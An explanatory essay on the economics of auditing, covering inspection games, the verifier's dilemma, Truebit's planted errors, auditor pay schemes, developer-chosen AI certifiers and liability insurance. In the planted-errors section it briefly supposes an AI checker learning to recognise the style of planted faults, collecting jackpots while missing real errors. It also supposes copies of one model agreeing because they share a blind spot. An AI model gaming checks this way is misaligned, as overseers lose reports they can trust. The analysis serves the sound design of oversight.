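In the example, 10% of changes are faulty and checkers examine 20% of changes. They miss four faults in five, so 8% of all changes go out with a fault.

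| Vendor's penalty | Checker's reward | Changes checked | Changes with a fault | Changes with an uncaught fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 4,500 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 5% | 4% |

A harsher penalty doesn't change the error rate in the long run. When the penalty rises from 2,000 to 4,500, the vendor at first skips its tests less often. With fewer faults to find, checks cost more than they earn, so checkers do fewer of them until skipping the tests is worth the risk again. By then 10% of changes are faulty, as before, but checkers examine only half as many changes, so more faults get through. Doubling the checker's reward or halving the cost of a check would halve the error rate.

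### When penalties work

The result assumes that the checker gets none of the penalty. If the checker received the vendor's whole penalty, raising that penalty from 2,000 to 4,500 would cut the error rate from 5% to 2.2%. The result also assumes that the vendor chooses whether to commit faults, because a penalty can't deter mistakes the vendor couldn't avoid.

Another assumption is that checkers decide each time whether a check is worth the money. If an auditor could instead commit to checking slightly more than 20% of changes at random, the vendor would lose money on average by skipping the tests, and would stop. The auditor would then have to keep checking without ever catching anything, which a bounty hunter would have no reason to do.

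*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) also proves a result about commitment, for an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are chances to cheat. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Suppose an auditor has one audit for two releases, and the vendor loses as much from a caught violation as it gains from an uncaught one. The auditor should then audit the first release with probability one third. If the auditor does audit the first release, the vendor can cheat freely on the second, so it helps to hide how many audits are left.

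People also respond to penalties more directly than the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for 30 rounds. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft earned 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the harsher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft fell too.

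In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) reported a later experiment with 200 people. Higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as expected in theory, but they also increased inspections, which should have stayed the same under the theory. Rauhut and Junker attributed the effect of penalties to limits on people's strategic reasoning. AI systems that train against each other for millions of rounds might behave more as the theory predicts, and penalties would then have less effect.

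In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated authors and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In a limited population, chance eventually eliminates either cheating or honesty, and a harsh penalty makes cheating more likely than honesty to disappear. A penalty that barely cancels the gain from cheating also works well against it. Cheating is most likely to take over at penalties between these two.

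When inspectors are extremely scarce, however, the size of the penalty no longer matters. If cheating also starts out rarer than *c*/*R*, inspectors lose money and give up, and cheating takes over completely. In these simulations, a strategy that dies out never returns, whereas real auditors could resume inspecting. But a few auditors facing many mostly sound AI systems would start in much the same position.

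### Prices and outsourced computation

Grossman and Stiglitz made a similar argument about markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If a price already reflected everything anyone could learn about an asset, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price could not reflect it. In their model, random changes in supply keep prices from revealing everything informed traders know. Traders buy information until the advantage it gives them just covers its cost, so prices have to stay somewhat wrong for traders to recover what they spend on research.

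The argument doesn't assume a dishonest author, so it also covers honest mistakes. It also implies a limit on what a sponsored market maker can achieve. In the earlier example, the average reward for a conclusive check falls from 32.5 to 5.6 if only one change in a hundred is faulty, and to 0.8 if only one in a thousand is.

In work on outsourced computation, Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called the problem the verifier's dilemma. Ethereum's miners at the time competed to add the next block of transactions, and they were also supposed to check the blocks that others added. Nobody paid them for checking, and a miner who spent long on it fell behind in competing for the next block, so it could make sense to accept other miners' blocks unchecked.

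*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that if checking has a cost, checkers can report only success or failure, and honest work always passes, then no payment scheme can sustain an equilibrium in which the author is always honest and the checker always checks. When the author is always honest, a checker who reports success without looking sends the same report as one who looked. Both get the same payment, but the one who didn't look avoids the cost of checking.

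*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies the argument to schemes for checking that someone trained an AI model as claimed. Cheating can become so rare that the reward for catching it, however large, doesn't cover the cost of checking.

The remedies change different parts of the earlier rule, under which a corrector searches only when *f* [*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > *c*. Planted errors raise *f*, and a salary covers *c*. Other schemes penalize an auditor for missing a fault, or raise *R* by giving the checker a stake in the harm a fault would cause.

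### Planted errors

If real errors are too rare for checking to pay, the organiser can add deliberate ones. The design of Truebit, a system for outsourcing long computations from Ethereum, does this at random. A contractor prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and a draw that the contractor can't predict decides which to submit. About one task in a thousand gets the wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check them all. The contractor then reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets what they paid for.

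The organiser has to fund the jackpots. If a check costs 100 and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, a single checker needs a jackpot of at least 100,000 to break even. If one task in ten contains a planted error, 1,000 is enough. Either way, the jackpots cost an average of 100 per task, the full cost of the check. Planted errors don't make checking cheaper, but they give checkers an income that doesn't depend on real errors. Truebit's designers estimated that customers would have to pay an extra 5 to 50 times the cost of the task, partly to ensure that every task attracted a checker.

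The jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the work. A contractor who has just submitted a planted error could tip off a friend, and one person could claim several shares under different names. Truebit's rules therefore require deposits and shrink the total payout steeply as more people claim it. But an attacker who finds a planted error could file a hundred claims on it to drive other checkers away, and then submit a false result. The designers' answer is for checkers to pick tasks at random and ignore such tricks. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that all of them miss a false result would be less than 1%.

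If one model writes all the planted errors and they share a recognisable style, an AI checker could also learn to spot that style and collect every jackpot while missing the real errors. The organiser would have to keep comparing the planted errors with real ones, which is difficult when real ones are rare.

When a checker reports a fault that nobody planted, someone still has to decide whether it is real. Zhao and colleagues propose doing without a trusted judge by combining planted items with payments that depend on how well checkers' reports agree. Their basic guarantee assumes the other checkers are honest, though the scheme tolerates some who aren't. Copies of one AI model could also agree because they share a blind spot, as the traders in Begin and colleagues' markets did. Zhao and colleagues calculated suitable payments for checking AI training runs, but a calculation can't show how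 real checkers would respond.

### Paying for the search

A salaried auditor gets paid for checking, even when they find nothing. At 100 per check, auditing slightly more than one change in five costs a little over 20 per change. In the inspection game, that audit rate is enough to make the vendor run its tests every time, provided the vendor believes the auditor is actually checking.

An employer may be unable to tell how hard an auditor works. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on delegated monitoring, considers an employer who sees only how many offenders an auditor catches. It shows that when several levels of effort would produce the same number of catches, the employer can get only the lowest. Suppose one auditor checks 10% of a vendor's changes, and 20% of all the changes are faulty. Another auditor checks 40%, which deters the vendor so well that only 5% are faulty. Both auditors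 find faults in 2% of changes. The employer can't tell them apart, so an auditor has no reason to do the extra work. Harsher punishment for offenders can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum effort the employer can get.

Planted faults can help here too, as an occasional test that replaces the jackpot and costs the employer much less. Suppose a careful auditor finds 80% of them and a careless one finds 20%. If the employer plants ten, the careful auditor will find at least five about 99% of the time, and the careless one about 3% of the time. The test works only if the auditor can't tell which systems contain the planted faults.

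### When developers hire their own auditors

An auditor can also have a reason not to report what it finds. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines proposals for governments to license private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five certifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A California bill would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

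Under these schemes the developer would typically choose the certifier and pay its fees. Suppose an auditor has a contract worth 600,000 and thinks reporting a serious fault brings a one-in-three chance of losing it. The report then costs the auditor 200,000 on average. In the earlier model, *L* applies only when the judge refuses a challenge, but this auditor can lose money even when everyone accepts the warning as correct.

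Supporters answer that the alternative is often no outside check. A member of Fathom, the non-profit behind several of these bills, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that existing transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Certifiers would also need a government licence, which they could lose, but that threat matters only if the government finds out about the faults they let through.

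Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor, even if the developer still pays. A regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors. Large customers could insist on an audit before they buy. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, suggested this when he launched an institute that promotes independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists philanthropic funds, an AI insurance company and some employees of frontier developers among the institute's backers.

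The usual objection to outside payers is that they know too little. Developers understand their systems better than any agency does, and they control access to those systems. A regulator that assigns an auditor also has to make the developer open its systems to the auditor, and needs enough expertise to recognise a superficial audit.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled a government that wants good auditors but can't tell them from bad ones. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Careful auditing costs an auditor 1 unit more than careless auditing. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Companies race to bring products to market and can go faster by neglecting safety. Before deciding whether to do so, they can see how good their auditor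 is.

The model mainly concerns cases where companies behave safely under careful auditors and unsafely under careless ones. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. A careful auditor has a safe client, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a careless auditor also catches nobody but has no extra costs. Auditors therefore stop taking care, and the companies become unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because careful auditors still have nobody to catch.

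The researchers instead propose paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from any who missed unsafe behaviour. The careful auditor finishes 0.2 ahead. The careless auditor's client behaves unsafely, so that auditor must return the money and ends up with nothing. Any payment above 1 makes care worthwhile. If careless auditors caught unsafe companies half the time, the payment would have to be above 1.33.

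In simulations where auditors and companies copied successful peers, these payments led many auditors to take care, though some became complacent again once companies behaved well. Adding a bounty weakened the effect. With very high payments, auditors kept slowing companies down even when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. A government regulator with the same ability to detect unsafe behaviour reduced risk further, but also held back more companies that society would have preferred to leave alone.

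The scheme depends on the government discovering what auditors miss, and the model assumes it always does. If it discovered only one miss in ten, a careless auditor would keep 90% of the payment on average, and the payment would have to exceed 10 to make careful auditing worthwhile. For a rare fault that may take years to show up, the chance of discovery could be even lower.

Auditors may also avoid a business where one miss can ruin them, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Those who take part can protect themselves by objecting to every doubtful system, because they lose money only for faults they miss. An auditor that discovers its own past mistake also has a reason to hide it.

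Bova and colleagues don't think their warning about bounties applies to ordinary bug bounties, which companies offer to learn about their own faults. The warning could apply if a regulator began punishing companies for what bounty hunters found. Their evidence comes from a model, and they call it tentative.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

An insurer that has to pay for the harm a fault causes can profit from audits even if almost all of them find nothing. Suppose one release in a thousand contains a fault that would cause $20 million of harm, an expected loss of $20,000 per release. An audit that catches 60% of such faults saves the insurer $12,000 on average, so it is worth buying at any lower price. AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance because insurers would back their assessments with their own capital.

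The insurer saves money only on harm it would otherwise have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it. Limits on cover also reduce the insurer's savings. If the policy in the example pays only the first $5 million, the audit is worth $3,000 to the insurer instead of $12,000.

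The largest possible disasters are therefore the hardest to cover. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds for them. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence, much as they require cover for nuclear plants. Investors would then have a reason to demand better safety, but they and the developer could disagree over whether an event met the definition.

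An insurer with many clients may pay for work that no single client would fund. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does. Similarly, a method for finding a whole class of AI faults could reduce claims from every developer the insurer covers.

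So far, some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes this to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use, how clients manage those models, or whether the safety controls clients describe exist. They therefore can't tell which clients are riskier, or which will take less care once insured. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security.

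Compulsory insurance would give insurers more power to demand access, because developers could no longer go without a policy. But developers could still look for an insurer that asked fewer questions and charged less. That insurer might do well for years, since a developer with 50 releases a year and one serious fault per thousand releases has a 95% chance of a year without one. An insurer that hires specialists to do its audits also has to judge whether they looked carefully, and a year without claims is almost no evidence either way.
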